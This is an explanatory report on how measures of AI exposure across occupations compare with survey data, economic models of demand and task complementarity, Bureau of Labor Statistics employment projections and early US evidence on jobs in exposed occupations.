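Customer service representatives rank near the top in both of the Bureau's usage sources (sixth in the first version of Microsoft's study), but they are less likely than the average worker to say they use AI. These findings could both be right. If a company's software uses Claude to answer a complaint before it reaches an employee, no employee has used AI. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that their survey captures only use that respondents are aware of, and they treat their figures as a lower bound. The survey is therefore more likely to miss AI that does the work without employees than AI that helps them.

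### What a survey adds to chat records

The researchers also compared the task index with records from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. The correlation across tasks was below 0.4 between any two of these four sources. The ten most common tasks accounted for 22 percent of AI use in the survey but 46 to 61 percent in the chat records.

Bick and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the generic labels, such as editing, that chats tend to get when the user's occupation is unknown. The survey starts with the respondent's occupation, so it can count a lawyer's request to improve a contract as legal work. But it asks about only ten activities per occupation and relies on people's memory of what they regularly do.

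Chat records also leave out people who don't use AI, so they can't show what share of an occupation uses it. The survey can measure that share, and it also shows large differences in AI use between people in the same job. A worker's occupation accounts for less than 18 percent of the variation in who uses AI. The exposure score by Felten and colleagues, the best predictor at the occupation level, accounts for less than 9 percent.

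Whether someone uses AI for a task depends much more on the person than on the task. The task explains about 11 percent of the variation, while the task and the person together explain 44 percent. Age, education, sex and race add very little. The researchers think experience with AI is part of the explanation. Among AI users, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, after adjustment for occupation and the number of tasks they do. This could also be because enthusiasts started earlier, but the results of further tests, based on people's other tasks and their use of AI at home, also fit the idea that experience matters.

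### Fewer than 17 workers per occupation

The survey's main weakness is its small size. If its 13,920 workers were spread evenly over the Bureau's 831 occupations, each occupation would have fewer than 17. Bick and colleagues use broader occupational categories and report figures only for those with at least 20 respondents. But if half of 20 respondents use AI, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 28 to 72 percent.

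Large occupations have much smaller margins of error. The overall ranking seems fairly reliable, since the correlation between rates in different rounds was about 0.8 among occupations with at least ten respondents in every round. Unusual results for small occupations deserve more suspicion, because the largest prediction errors in a long list tend to come from occupations whose few respondents happened to be atypical.

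Construction equipment operators may be such a case. Perhaps 60.7 percent of them do use AI at work, but operators who take paid online surveys may be more comfortable with computers than their colleagues. Some respondents may also be recorded under the wrong occupation. About 60 percent did not choose one of the job titles that appeared as they typed, so an algorithm suggested occupations for them to choose from.

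The Bureau could use the survey to check its categories for large occupations, but if it replaced the chat records with the survey, many small occupations would have no usable figure. Combining responses from several years would help, although AI use is changing so quickly that the oldest answers would soon be out of date.

### Helping workers or replacing them

The correlations and the survey can't show whether AI will help people in an exposed occupation or do their work instead. Two other official bodies account for this distinction in their indexes, to different degrees.

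The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published an updated index of exposure to generative AI in 2025. It scores how far AI could automate each task and groups occupations by both the average score and how much the scores vary between tasks. Two invented occupations with four tasks each show why the variation matters:

| Occupation | Task scores | Average | Typical distance from average |
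|---|---|---|---|
| Form checker | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Site surveyor | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A ranking based on averages treats the surveyor and the form checker as equal. But AI could do half of the surveyor's tasks almost completely and would leave the other half to a person, while it could do part of each of the form checker's tasks. The ILO puts occupations in its highest group when nearly all their tasks score high, which would leave little of the work for people. The method does not show whether an employer would cut the job.

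Statistics Canada separates the two possibilities more directly. Its estimates, first published in 2024, start with the exposure score by Felten and colleagues, then add a measure of complementarity, or how likely AI is to support workers in an occupation instead of replacing them. This measure, by Pizzinelli and colleagues, uses O*NET's data on working conditions and the preparation each occupation requires. Complementarity is higher where, for example, mistakes have serious consequences or the work requires long training, because people are less likely to let AI act alone. Statistics Canada sorts occupations into three groups: low exposure, high exposure with high complementarity, and high exposure with low complementarity.

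This is more useful to someone planning a career, but it depends on assumptions about what employers, customers and regulators will accept. One problem with those assumptions is that responsibility for other people's safety, which may protect workers from replacement, can also stop them from using AI at all. In the US survey, only 10.4 percent of licensed practical and vocational nurses use AI at work, and the rate for evaluating patients' or clients' conditions is 4.2 percent. Workers in an occupation with high complementarity may therefore get little help from AI for some time.

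The Bureau doesn't distinguish between AI performing work and assisting with it, so it avoids predicting the effects on workers or appearing to say which jobs will disappear. Its sources could not support such a claim about job losses. Tomlinson and colleagues warn against concluding from their data that occupations will lose jobs where AI performs the work and gain pay where it assists. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, three of whom work at the ILO, also conclude that it is still unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers.

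The Bureau's categories do, however, partly reflect whether AI automates tasks or only helps with them. Anthropic's coverage score gives fully automated tasks twice the weight of tasks where Claude only helps, and the Bureau includes this score in every occupation's usage number. An occupation can therefore rank higher because people hand over its tasks completely, but readers can't tell this from its category. Publishing the automated share of each occupation's recorded use next to the category would have kept some of that information without predicting what employers will do.

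The loss of detail mainly affects people comparing occupations with the same label. Personal financial advisors and customer service representatives are both in the very high category, but about four in five advisors say they use AI themselves, while most customer service representatives say they don't.

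## What economic theory says about exposed jobs

AI can do or help with much of the work of both web developers and customer service representatives, but employers could still want more of one and fewer of the other. Labor-saving technology can increase employment in an occupation if people buy much more of the occupation's output when it gets cheaper. In recent economic models, the outcome also depends on how an occupation's tasks relate to each other and which of them AI takes over.

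### How much more people buy

Suppose an occupation has ten tasks that take equal time, and AI halves the time needed for four of them. Those four tasks would then take 20 percent of the original total time instead of 40 percent, so each unit of output would need 20 percent less labor. If customers bought the same amount as before, employers would need 20 percent fewer workers.

But lower costs can lead to lower prices, and people usually buy more when prices fall. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose the price also falls by 20 percent and the elasticity, *e*, is constant. Sales are then multiplied by 0.8^(−*e*), and each unit needs 0.8 times as much labor, so:

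new employment = old employment × 0.8^(1 − *e*)

| Elasticity (*e*) | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | 0 |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

The occupation's exposure is the same in all three rows, but employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

This calculation assumes that labor is the only cost, AI is free, wages don't change and competition forces companies to pass the whole saving on to customers. More realistic assumptions usually make the result worse for workers. If labor is only half of the cost, the price falls by 10 percent instead of 20. Employment then falls by 6 percent even with an elasticity of 1.5, and it grows only if the elasticity is above about 2.1. If companies keep the whole saving as profit, the price doesn't fall and employment drops by 20 percent, whatever the elasticity.

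Few occupations have good estimates of elasticity. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), an OpenAI report, used the language model GPT-5.4 to estimate how much more of each occupation's output people would buy within two or three years if its price fell by 10 percent. Software developers and graphic designers had some of the highest estimated elasticities, and firefighters and home health aides had some of the lowest.

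Richmond calls GPT-5.4's elasticity estimates rough indicators. For teachers they range from 0.3 to 0.45, well below the 0.72 that Richmond cites from a study of Wisconsin. In the ten-task example, employment would fall by 6 percent with the Wisconsin figure and by 12 to 14 percent with GPT-5.4's estimates. Richmond also found almost no correlation between elasticity and exposure. If that is right, an occupation's exposure category doesn't help predict how demand for its work will respond.

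### Tasks that depend on one another

The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that its five sources don't account for complementarities, which are cases where doing one task well makes another more valuable. The ten-task example also leaves them out, because it only adds up the time saved.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which the quality of every task affects the value of all the others. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which the economist Michael Kremer used in 1993 as a model for production where one bad step can ruin everything. In such a job, output is the product of the tasks' qualities:

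output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of task *n*

In the model, as Imas explains it in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. When AI takes over a task, the worker can spend more time on the rest, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism.

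For example, a hypothetical consultant spends four hours each on researching a market, analyzing the figures and presenting the results. If AI does the analysis, the consultant has six hours for each of the other two tasks. The table sets the consultant's original quality at 1.

| Who does the analysis | Research | Analysis | Presentation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
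| AI, equally good | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| AI, half as good | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| AI, 40% as good | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.90 |

Output rises even when AI is only half as good as the consultant at analysis. In general, if AI takes over *k* of *n* tasks, output rises when:

AI's quality ÷ worker's original quality > ((*n* − *k*) ÷ *n*)^((*n* − *k*) ÷ *k*)

For the consultant, the threshold is about 0.44.

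Automating one task also changes whether it makes sense to automate the next. Once AI does the analysis, the consultant does better research, so letting AI take over the research too would raise output only if its quality were at least 0.75. Gans and Goldfarb also find that companies may have to automate several tasks together or none at all, even if AI improves gradually. Workers' income can rise while AI does part of the job, because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, exposure indices that add up task scores will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

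This conclusion comes from a theoretical model, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the model's formula. In a job with ten such tasks, if AI matched the worker's quality on four of them, output in the model would rise about 21-fold. That is hard to believe of any real job, and it follows from the model's assumption that quality rises in proportion to the time spent on a task, without limit. The general point that workers may become more valuable when AI does part of their job is more plausible than these numbers. Whether employers then need more workers depends on demand.

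The focus mechanism also helps workers only as long as they have tasks left. Imas argues that companies have the strongest incentive to automate the last task, because automating it saves the worker's whole wage. A company might not spend $10 million to automate one of twenty tasks, but it might if the other nineteen were already automated. Workers could therefore become steadily more valuable and then suddenly lose their jobs.

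For this reason, Imas worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who do at least seven or eight tasks that depend on one another. Judged by exposure to language models, the consultants would seem to be at greater risk. One weakness of this argument is that the number of tasks depends on how finely someone divides the work. Driving could count as one task or as several, such as steering, planning a route and dealing with bad weather.

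The order of tasks matters too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues found that the steps AI carries out tend to come one after another, and that AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered among steps it can't do. A claims clerk who reads a form, extracts the figures and drafts a letter could hand all three steps to AI at once. If the clerk has to phone someone after each step, AI will probably save less time, even though the same steps are exposed.

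### Exposure concentrated in a few tasks

Employment can also depend on how evenly exposure is spread over an occupation's tasks, which the ILO's index takes into account. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which displaced operators, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The economists can use the saved time for research or teaching, but the operators had little other work to turn to.

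Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, turn this into a model with two measures. Mean exposure is the average over an occupation's tasks, weighted by their importance. Concentration is the weighted average of the squared differences between each task's exposure and that mean. In simplified form:

change in employment ≈ −*a* × mean exposure + *b* × concentration + effect of the employer's growth

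The number *b* is positive because workers can shift their time to tasks that AI affects less. The number *a* is positive if AI replaces labor within a task more readily than employers expand their use of an occupation as its work becomes cheaper. If the employers' response is stronger, exposure can raise employment even when it is spread evenly across tasks.

The invented form checker and site surveyor from the discussion of the ILO's index have the same mean exposure, but the form checker's concentration is 0 and the surveyor's is 0.16. The model therefore predicts a better outcome for the surveyor.

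Hampole and colleagues tested these predictions with about 58 million LinkedIn profiles linked to publicly traded US companies. They identified employees who built AI systems for their employers and used a language model to extract more than a million uses of AI from those employees' job descriptions. They then compared the wording of each use with the wording of O*NET's tasks, so the same occupation could have different exposure at a bank and at a retailer.

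Companies that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers used the fact that some companies had long hired from universities that later produced many AI graduates. These companies could adopt AI more cheaply for reasons that probably had little to do with their need for particular occupations.

They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure reduced an occupation's share of employment within a company by about 14.5 percent over five years. The same increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5 percent. An occupation one standard deviation above average on both would therefore lose roughly 7 percent of its share. This combination is fairly common because the two measures are correlated at about 0.67.

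Within companies, employment in highly exposed, well-paid jobs fell by about 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed jobs. But companies that adopted AI grew faster and employed more people in exposed jobs, which slightly more than made up for this loss. Jobs with low exposure aren't necessarily safe. Food preparation workers, for example, lost employment share because their employers were less likely to adopt AI and grew more slowly.

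These results are the most direct evidence that exposure scores should record more than an average, but the data end in 2023, so they mostly cover older kinds of AI. LinkedIn overrepresents professionals, and the method misses companies that buy AI systems instead of building them. The estimates also compare occupations with one another, so they can't show whether AI raised or lowered total employment.

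### Expert and routine tasks

David Autor and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ask instead whether AI removes the hardest or the easiest parts of a job. In *Expertise* (2025), they compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations but had opposite effects on the skill needed for the remaining tasks.

For accounting clerks, computers did much of the basic bookkeeping and left the clerks with problems that require training. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so the model predicts higher pay and lower employment. For inventory clerks, computers did the more skilled tasks, such as checking prices, and left the clerks with counting and stocking. More people could do that work, so the model predicts lower pay and higher employment. Both predictions are relative to the economy as a whole.

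| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The figures fit the predictions, but two occupations are weak evidence on their own. The growth of online shopping, for example, probably also created jobs for inventory clerks.

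Autor and Thompson compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They measured expertise by how rare and specialized the words in each description were. When occupations lost their less expert tasks, pay generally rose and employment fell, while pay fell and employment rose in those that lost expert tasks. Separately, employment tended to fall in occupations that lost tasks overall.

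The pattern is statistically clear, but changes in expertise alone explain only about 2 percent of the variation in employment growth between occupations. The model also assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that nobody can automate. Telephone operators are a counterexample, since their employment collapsed.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because each clerk became more productive and businesses didn't need that much more accounting. Their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity of demand above 1. Whether clerks became scarce or employers needed fewer of them matters a great deal to someone training for the job, because only scarcity means that a qualified person can easily find work.

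The expertise argument also partly conflicts with the concentration argument. If AI takes over only the easy tasks in an occupation, this concentration helps employment in Hampole and colleagues' model, because workers can spend more time on the hard tasks. Autor and Thompson expect pay to rise but employment to fall, because fewer people can do the remaining work. Both could be right over different periods, since current workers can shift their time within a few years, while changes in who enters an occupation may take decades.

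In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson apply the same reasoning to AI and argue that AI could raise barriers to some elite occupations while opening others to people with less training. A legal translator would be left with the expert work if AI handled formatting and filing, but with mostly routine work if AI translated well. A task-based exposure score could be the same in both cases.

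### What a classification would have to record

To reflect these distinctions, a table of occupations would need several more columns:

| Information | What it would help predict | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of demand and labor's share of costs | Whether lower costs lead to more jobs | Few reliable estimates exist |
| Variation in exposure between tasks | Whether workers can shift their time | Existing task ratings |
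| Order of tasks, and which ones hold up others | Whether partial automation saves much labor | New research on how people work |
| Expertise of exposed tasks compared with the rest | Pay, and who can enter the occupation | Measures such as Autor and Thompson's |

Richmond's framework is an attempt at a fuller classification. It asks whether AI can do much of an occupation's work, whether a person is still necessary for legal, personal or physical reasons, and whether demand would grow enough to absorb the gain in productivity. The resulting groups are:

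- 18 percent of jobs at higher risk of automation in the short term
- 24 percent that may decline in number, though people remain necessary for key tasks
- 12 percent that could grow because of AI
- 46 percent with less immediate change

According to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), customer service is in the group at higher risk and software developers are in the group that could grow. The Bureau's categories can't distinguish between these two groups.

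However, the distinction depends on uncertain judgments. GPT-5.4 estimated the need for a person and the elasticity of demand. Richmond counts a person as necessary for court reporting, because most jurisdictions require one to certify the transcript, but not for customer service, even though many callers prefer to talk to a human. Counting that preference could move customer service representatives, one of the largest occupations, to another group. Richmond also found that people use ChatGPT about three times as much for work in the higher-risk group as for work in jobs facing less immediate pressure, but usage data don't show whether the higher-risk jobs will disappear.

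There is a good case for the Bureau's simpler approach, because an error in elasticity can change the predicted direction of employment, not just the size of the change. In the ten-task example, employment falls 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.9 and rises 2 percent with an elasticity of 1.1. GPT-5.4's figures for teachers differ from the Wisconsin estimate by more than that 0.2 gap. A federal label of "likely to grow" would suggest far more certainty than the evidence supports. It would also be a forecast, and the Bureau already publishes separate employment projections.

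## What the Bureau projects for exposed occupations

In its employment projections, the Bureau considers much of what its exposure categories leave out, including whether demand for an occupation's work will grow. It projects growth for some highly exposed occupations and decline for others. The Bureau assumes that productivity will rise at about its historical pace, so the projections are least reliable if AI changes work much faster than earlier technologies did.

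### How AI enters the projections

An occupation's projection adds up the jobs that the Bureau expects it to have in every industry:

projected employment = sum over industries of (industry's projected employment × occupation's projected share)

Suppose the insurance industry has 1 million jobs, and claims adjusters hold 10 percent of them. Suppose also that the Bureau expects the industry to grow by 4 percent, but expects AI to reduce the adjusters' share to 9 percent. The number of adjusters would then fall from 100,000 to 93,600. Without the change in share, it would rise to 104,000.

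For the 2024 to 2034 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a list of its reasons for changing these shares. Claims adjusters lose share because software and AI will automate much of their work. Computer user support specialists lose share partly because chatbots can solve most users' problems. Training and development specialists gain share because AI and other new technology increase the need for training. The list gives the direction of each change but not its size, so when several causes affect an occupation, readers can't tell how much of a projected decline the Bureau attributes to AI.

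AI can also affect whole industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the industry that includes data centers will grow 25.1 percent between 2025 and 2035, adding 120,400 jobs. It expects utilities to grow faster than any other major sector, at 9.8 percent, partly because AI needs so much electricity. Exposure scores don't measure this added demand, which could give someone who maintains power equipment more work even if AI can do almost none of that work.

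### What counts as convincing evidence

*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) uses two older technologies to explain when the Bureau adjusts its figures. One was the digital camera, which was already replacing film in the early 2000s. Employment data did not yet show a decline in photographic process workers, but the Bureau adjusted its models and projected that the number of these workers would fall 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014.

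In the 2010s, many people thought self-driving vehicles would soon replace truck drivers. The Bureau made no adjustment to its projections, because it expected regulation and safety concerns to slow the technology down. The number of heavy-truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

The Bureau projected the right direction both times, but the number of photographic process workers fell from 86,300 to 28,800, or 67 percent, almost three times the projected decline. The caution that kept the Bureau from raising a false alarm about trucks may also have led it to underestimate a change that was already under way.

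The article then applies this approach to AI. Insurers photograph damaged property with drones, and AI can use the photographs to produce a first estimate of the payout, which adjusters used to prepare. Machovec and her coauthors judged the effect on employment clear enough to lower the projection for claims adjusters. The Bureau expected their employment to fall 4.4 percent between 2023 and 2033. A year later, *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) projected a decline of 5.1 percent.

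Personal financial advisors, who are in the very high category, also face competition from "robo-advisors," software that already suggests how much to save and where to invest it. Yet the Bureau projected that employment of human advisors would grow 17.1 percent between 2023 and 2033. Machovec and colleagues attribute the growth to an aging population, because older people have more savings, more complicated finances and less trust in the technology. In a 2023 survey they cite, only 5.9 percent of robo-advisor users were 60 or older.

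This argument about demand is more informative than a task score, but many people who were in their fifties in 2023 will be in their sixties by 2033, and they may keep using the software they are used to. The survey also asked about robo-advisors, which are much more limited than an LLM that can discuss a client's whole situation.

The Bureau projected that employment of software developers would grow 17.9 percent. It relied on the elasticity of demand. If AI makes software cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that companies need more developers. Machovec and her coauthors accept that productivity could instead grow faster than demand, but they found no clear evidence that it would.

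Such judgments can change within a year. The same article predicted that growing demand for database administrators would outweigh the effects of automation, and gave their projected growth as 8.2 percent. In explaining its next edition of projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics listed the occupation as losing share because software was automating its tasks and other occupations were taking them over.

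### Why the Bureau does not assume faster progress

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' explanation for keeping the historical rate of productivity growth relies on another assumption, that the economy will be at full employment in the final year of the projections. Full employment means that almost everyone who wants a job has one, so total employment depends mainly on the size of the labor force.

If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the Bureau's model would project more output but the same employment. Uneven gains would move workers between industries. The Bureau could model this, but it has no data on how the gains would differ by industry and considers guesses about them "highly speculative."

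An invented economy with two industries of 50 workers each shows the difference. If AI makes all the workers 25 percent more productive and customers buy 25 percent more from both industries, each industry still needs 50 workers. Now suppose that only the first industry becomes more productive, and its customers buy just 10 percent more. It then needs 44 workers:

50 × 1.10 ÷ 1.25 = 44

Under the full-employment assumption, the other six workers find jobs in the second industry. In reality, some of them might stay unemployed or stop looking for work. Because the Bureau's method relies on this assumption, its projected total of 176.2 million jobs in 2035 is not evidence that AI will leave overall employment intact.

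The most serious objection to using the historical rate is that it could be wrong. The Bureau concedes that if technology advances much more rapidly than it has in the past, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results."

The Bureau assumes that AI will be adopted slowly. The survey by Bick and colleagues only partly supports this, because it found that AI use at work was widespread but shallow.

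The lack of industry data is a good reason to leave faster progress out of the main projections, but a weaker reason not to publish a second scenario alongside them. Even a rough scenario, clearly labeled as speculative, would show which occupations' figures depend most on the assumed pace of progress.

### Growth and decline among exposed occupations

The Bureau projects that employment will fall 5 percent for customer service representatives and grow nearly 4 percent for web developers, though both occupations are in the very high exposure category. According to TechInformed, the Bureau projects the decline in customer service jobs because it expects advances in AI and in speech and language processing to let computers handle more interactions with customers.

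The Bureau projects that employment of data scientists will grow 34.6 percent. Data scientists spend much of their time writing code and analyzing data, which LLMs can help with, but the Bureau expects companies to need more of them to develop and deploy AI systems. It projects that office and administrative support occupations will lose 752,100 jobs, the most of any major group.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the projected change from 2025 to 2035 for every major group. This table compares some that mostly involve work at a computer with some that mostly involve physical work:

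| Mostly computer work | Projected change | Mostly physical work | Projected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | +7.3% | Healthcare support | +13.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | +6.8% | Construction and extraction | +5.1% |
| Business and financial operations | +5.5% | Transportation and material moving | +4.3% |
| Legal | +2.9% | Production | −0.4% |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% | Farming, fishing and forestry | −1.5% |

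Exposure depends largely on whether work is done on a computer or is physical, but that divide is a poor predictor of projected growth, because both sides of the table include growing and shrinking groups. Computer and office occupations are almost equally exposed in theory. According to Anthropic, computer and mathematical occupations average 94 percent on the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and office and administrative support averages 90 percent. Yet the Bureau expects computer and mathematical employment to grow about twice as fast as total employment, and office employment to shrink faster than that of any other group.

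Some of the largest projected declines have causes besides AI, so the size of an exposed occupation's decline does not measure AI's effect on it. TechInformed reports that the Bureau expects employment to fall 34 percent for word processors and typists, nearly 28 percent for telephone operators, and 26 percent for both switchboard operators and data entry keyers. Telephone and switchboard operators lose work to automated phone systems. Word processors and typists lose work partly because other employees now type their own documents. Data entry keyers lose work partly to software that reads printed text and to workers who record data on mobile devices.

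The Bureau often projects slow growth instead of decline for occupations where it expects AI to reduce demand. Among 16 occupations outside office work that *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* lists as affected by AI, the Bureau expects only three to shrink: claims adjusters, medical transcriptionists, and broadcast announcers and disc jockeys. It projects 1.7 percent growth for interpreters and translators, though it writes that AI translation is already reducing demand for them.

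Comparing that edition with the latest one gives some idea of how much a year of progress in AI affected the figures.

| Occupation or group | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | +3.1% | +3.5% |
| Data scientists | +33.5% | +34.6% |
| Business and financial operations | +5.2% | +5.5% |
| Legal | +2.7% | +2.9% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | +2.8% | +1.5% |
| Sales | −2.0% | −1.4% |
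| Office and administrative support | −3.9% | −4.0% |

Only the arts and media group's projection worsened much, and the Bureau says generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in that group. The projections for office and legal work barely changed, which could mean that the Bureau had already accounted for AI's likely effects there, or that its method is slow to reflect new evidence. The two editions also start from different years, so small differences between them may have nothing to do with AI.

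### Exposed jobs with and without a degree

Michael Horrigan and Erik Vasilauskas of the Upjohn Institute, a labor research organization, compared the Bureau's 2024 to 2034 projections with their own measure of exposure to AI and digital automation. Horrigan, the institute's president, had worked at the Bureau for more than 30 years. He and Vasilauskas ranked O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities by exposure, then divided occupations into four groups from least to most exposed.

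All four groups have positive projected growth, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026). Within the most exposed group, however, growth depends on the education that an occupation usually requires:

| Education usually required | Projected change, 2024–34 |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | +7.2% |
| Some college or an associate's degree | −4.2% |
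| High school diploma or less | −3.6% |

Exposed occupations that require a bachelor's degree account for nearly 40 percent of all projected job growth, or about 2 million jobs. Nearly all legal, business and financial employment is in the most exposed group, along with about three-quarters of computer and mathematical employment.

For someone choosing a career, this split is more informative than the exposure label. A student who avoided every highly exposed occupation would rule out many that the Bureau expects to grow.

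The Upjohn Institute suggests that AI may complement workers in some professions while doing more of the routine clerical work. The Bureau's figures are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because they are projections and don't separate the effect of AI from other causes. Demand for clerks was falling long before LLMs existed, so the Bureau could have projected a similar split without considering AI.

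The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* described an earlier version of the study in October 2025. That version used 16 tasks that AI might affect and the projections for 2023 to 2033. It found a similar pattern, with growth for accountants, engineers and information security analysts and decline for clerical jobs. The pattern therefore doesn't seem to depend on one exposure measure, but both versions rely on the Bureau's judgment about which occupations will grow.

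### Do the projections confirm the coverage score?

Massenkoff and McCrory used the Bureau's projections to check Anthropic's coverage score. In a regression that gave larger occupations more weight, each additional 10 percentage points of coverage was associated with 0.6 points less projected growth between 2024 and 2034. They found no such relationship using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues alone. Anthropic describes the result as "some validation" because the Bureau's analysts made their estimates independently, but also calls the relationship slight.

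The link between coverage and projected growth is slight. Even for computer programmers, who have the highest coverage, the regression implies only 4.5 percentage points less growth over ten years than for an occupation with no coverage. For data entry keyers it implies about 4 points less, though the Bureau's latest projection for them is a fall of 26 percent. Factors other than coverage must account for most of an occupation's projection. The estimate also depends on whose conversations are used to calculate the score. Yin and Ogut found a much weaker link after reweighting Claude use to match the workforce.

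The projections also aren't fully independent of exposure measures, since the Bureau's staff used the Felten and Eloundou scores to choose which occupations to research. They then adjusted some projections based on what they found, according to *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, a Bureau poster about its methods. Anthropic's score also depends partly on the Eloundou ratings.

If two occupations have equally good reasons for a reduced projection but only one has a high exposure score, the Bureau is more likely to study that one and find the reasons. It then lowers that occupation's projection and leaves the other's unchanged, so exposure appears to predict decline partly because analysts used it to choose which occupations to study.

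This probably doesn't explain the whole result. The Bureau used the scores to choose what to study, not to calculate the projections, and its research raised the figures for some exposed occupations and lowered them for others. If the choice of occupations had strongly lowered the projections for exposed ones, the Eloundou ratings should also correlate with the projections, but Massenkoff and McCrory found that they don't.

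Another explanation is that coverage reflects older trends. Claude's automated uses include customer service and data entry, which companies had been automating by other means for years. The Bureau starts from historical data, so it would project weak growth for such occupations even if its analysts had never considered AI. Comparing the coverage score with projections from before ChatGPT could test this. If the relationship was just as strong then, it would be weak evidence of an effect from LLMs.

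The regression therefore supports the coverage score only weakly. The score tends to be higher where the Bureau expects less growth, but whether it will predict actual job losses depends partly on how good the Bureau's projections are.

### How accurate past projections were

Massenkoff collected about 80 years of the Bureau's published outlooks for occupations and used an LLM to turn their predictions, which were often in words, into numbers. Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025) reports that occupations the Bureau expected to grow strongly did grow significantly more than those it expected to grow slowly or decline. But the predictions were only a little better than assuming that each occupation's growth over the previous decade would continue.

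This is partly good news for people choosing a career, because it means jobs have usually disappeared over decades, which gives workers time to notice. It also weakens the validation of the coverage score. If the Bureau's projections add little to past trends, a score that correlates with the projections may mainly reflect those trends.

Some of the Bureau's reasoning about new technology was also wrong. In 1963 it expected supersonic airliners to slow the growth in pilot jobs, since faster planes could carry more passengers without a larger fleet. This reasoning was much like current arguments about AI and productivity. However, airlines never adopted supersonic planes on the scale the Bureau had imagined.

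The Bureau is cautious partly because fears about automation have been exaggerated. *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), a Bureau article by the sociologist Michael Handel, examined occupations often described as vulnerable to AI and robots and found little evidence of dramatic changes in their employment. Conversable Economist's *technology and job categories in decline* (2022) notes that Handel's data run from 1999 to just before the pandemic, with projections to 2029. They are good evidence against earlier predictions of sudden job losses, but the observed data end before companies had anything like current LLMs.

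Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that the Bureau often gets the direction of change right but has underestimated the total change in the mix of occupations by a factor of two to three. Technology causes the largest errors. The Bureau projected 23 percent growth in the number of data scientists. The number grew 553 percent, though some of this growth may be people who previously did similar work under other job titles. The Bureau also expected employment in retail sales to stay stable, but it began to fall after 2014.

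Heppner's factor of two or three describes the whole labor market, so it can't be used to correct the projection for a single occupation. But it suggests that the projected 5 percent decline for customer service representatives could easily be too small. The Daily Herald reports that their employment fell 4.8 percent in the year to May 2025, almost as much as the Bureau projects for the following ten years.

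The Bureau of Labor Statistics recommends paying more attention to the direction and relative size of projected changes than to exact values. Its record supports relying on direction, but relative size is less certain for occupations affected by new technology. The growth in data scientist jobs and the collapse in photographic processing jobs were both much larger than the Bureau had expected.

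## What has happened to employment in exposed occupations

By mid-2026, researchers had found no general loss of jobs in US occupations with high AI exposure, but several had found weaker hiring of workers in their early twenties. They disagree about how much of that weakness AI has caused. No published study yet appears to use the Bureau's four categories, which came out in August 2026, so the evidence comes from other exposure measures, including some that the Bureau combined.

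### Eighteen occupations on an older list

In November 2024, the Bureau published an earlier, much shorter list of 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs in all, in which it reasonably expected AI to have an impact. According to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, employment in these occupations fell 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8 percent. The figures come from the Bureau's yearly employment and wage statistics, released in May 2026.

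One of the 18 occupations, medical secretaries and assistants, was growing quickly along with healthcare. Employment in the other 17 fell 1.6 percent, as it had the year before. That is a loss of about 150,000 jobs out of a little over 9 million, and most of it was among customer service representatives, whose employment fell by 130,180. Total employment in the remaining 16 occupations hardly fell. Some of them lost jobs, including general secretaries (down 31,030) and sales representatives for nontechnical products (down 28,670), so others must have grown.

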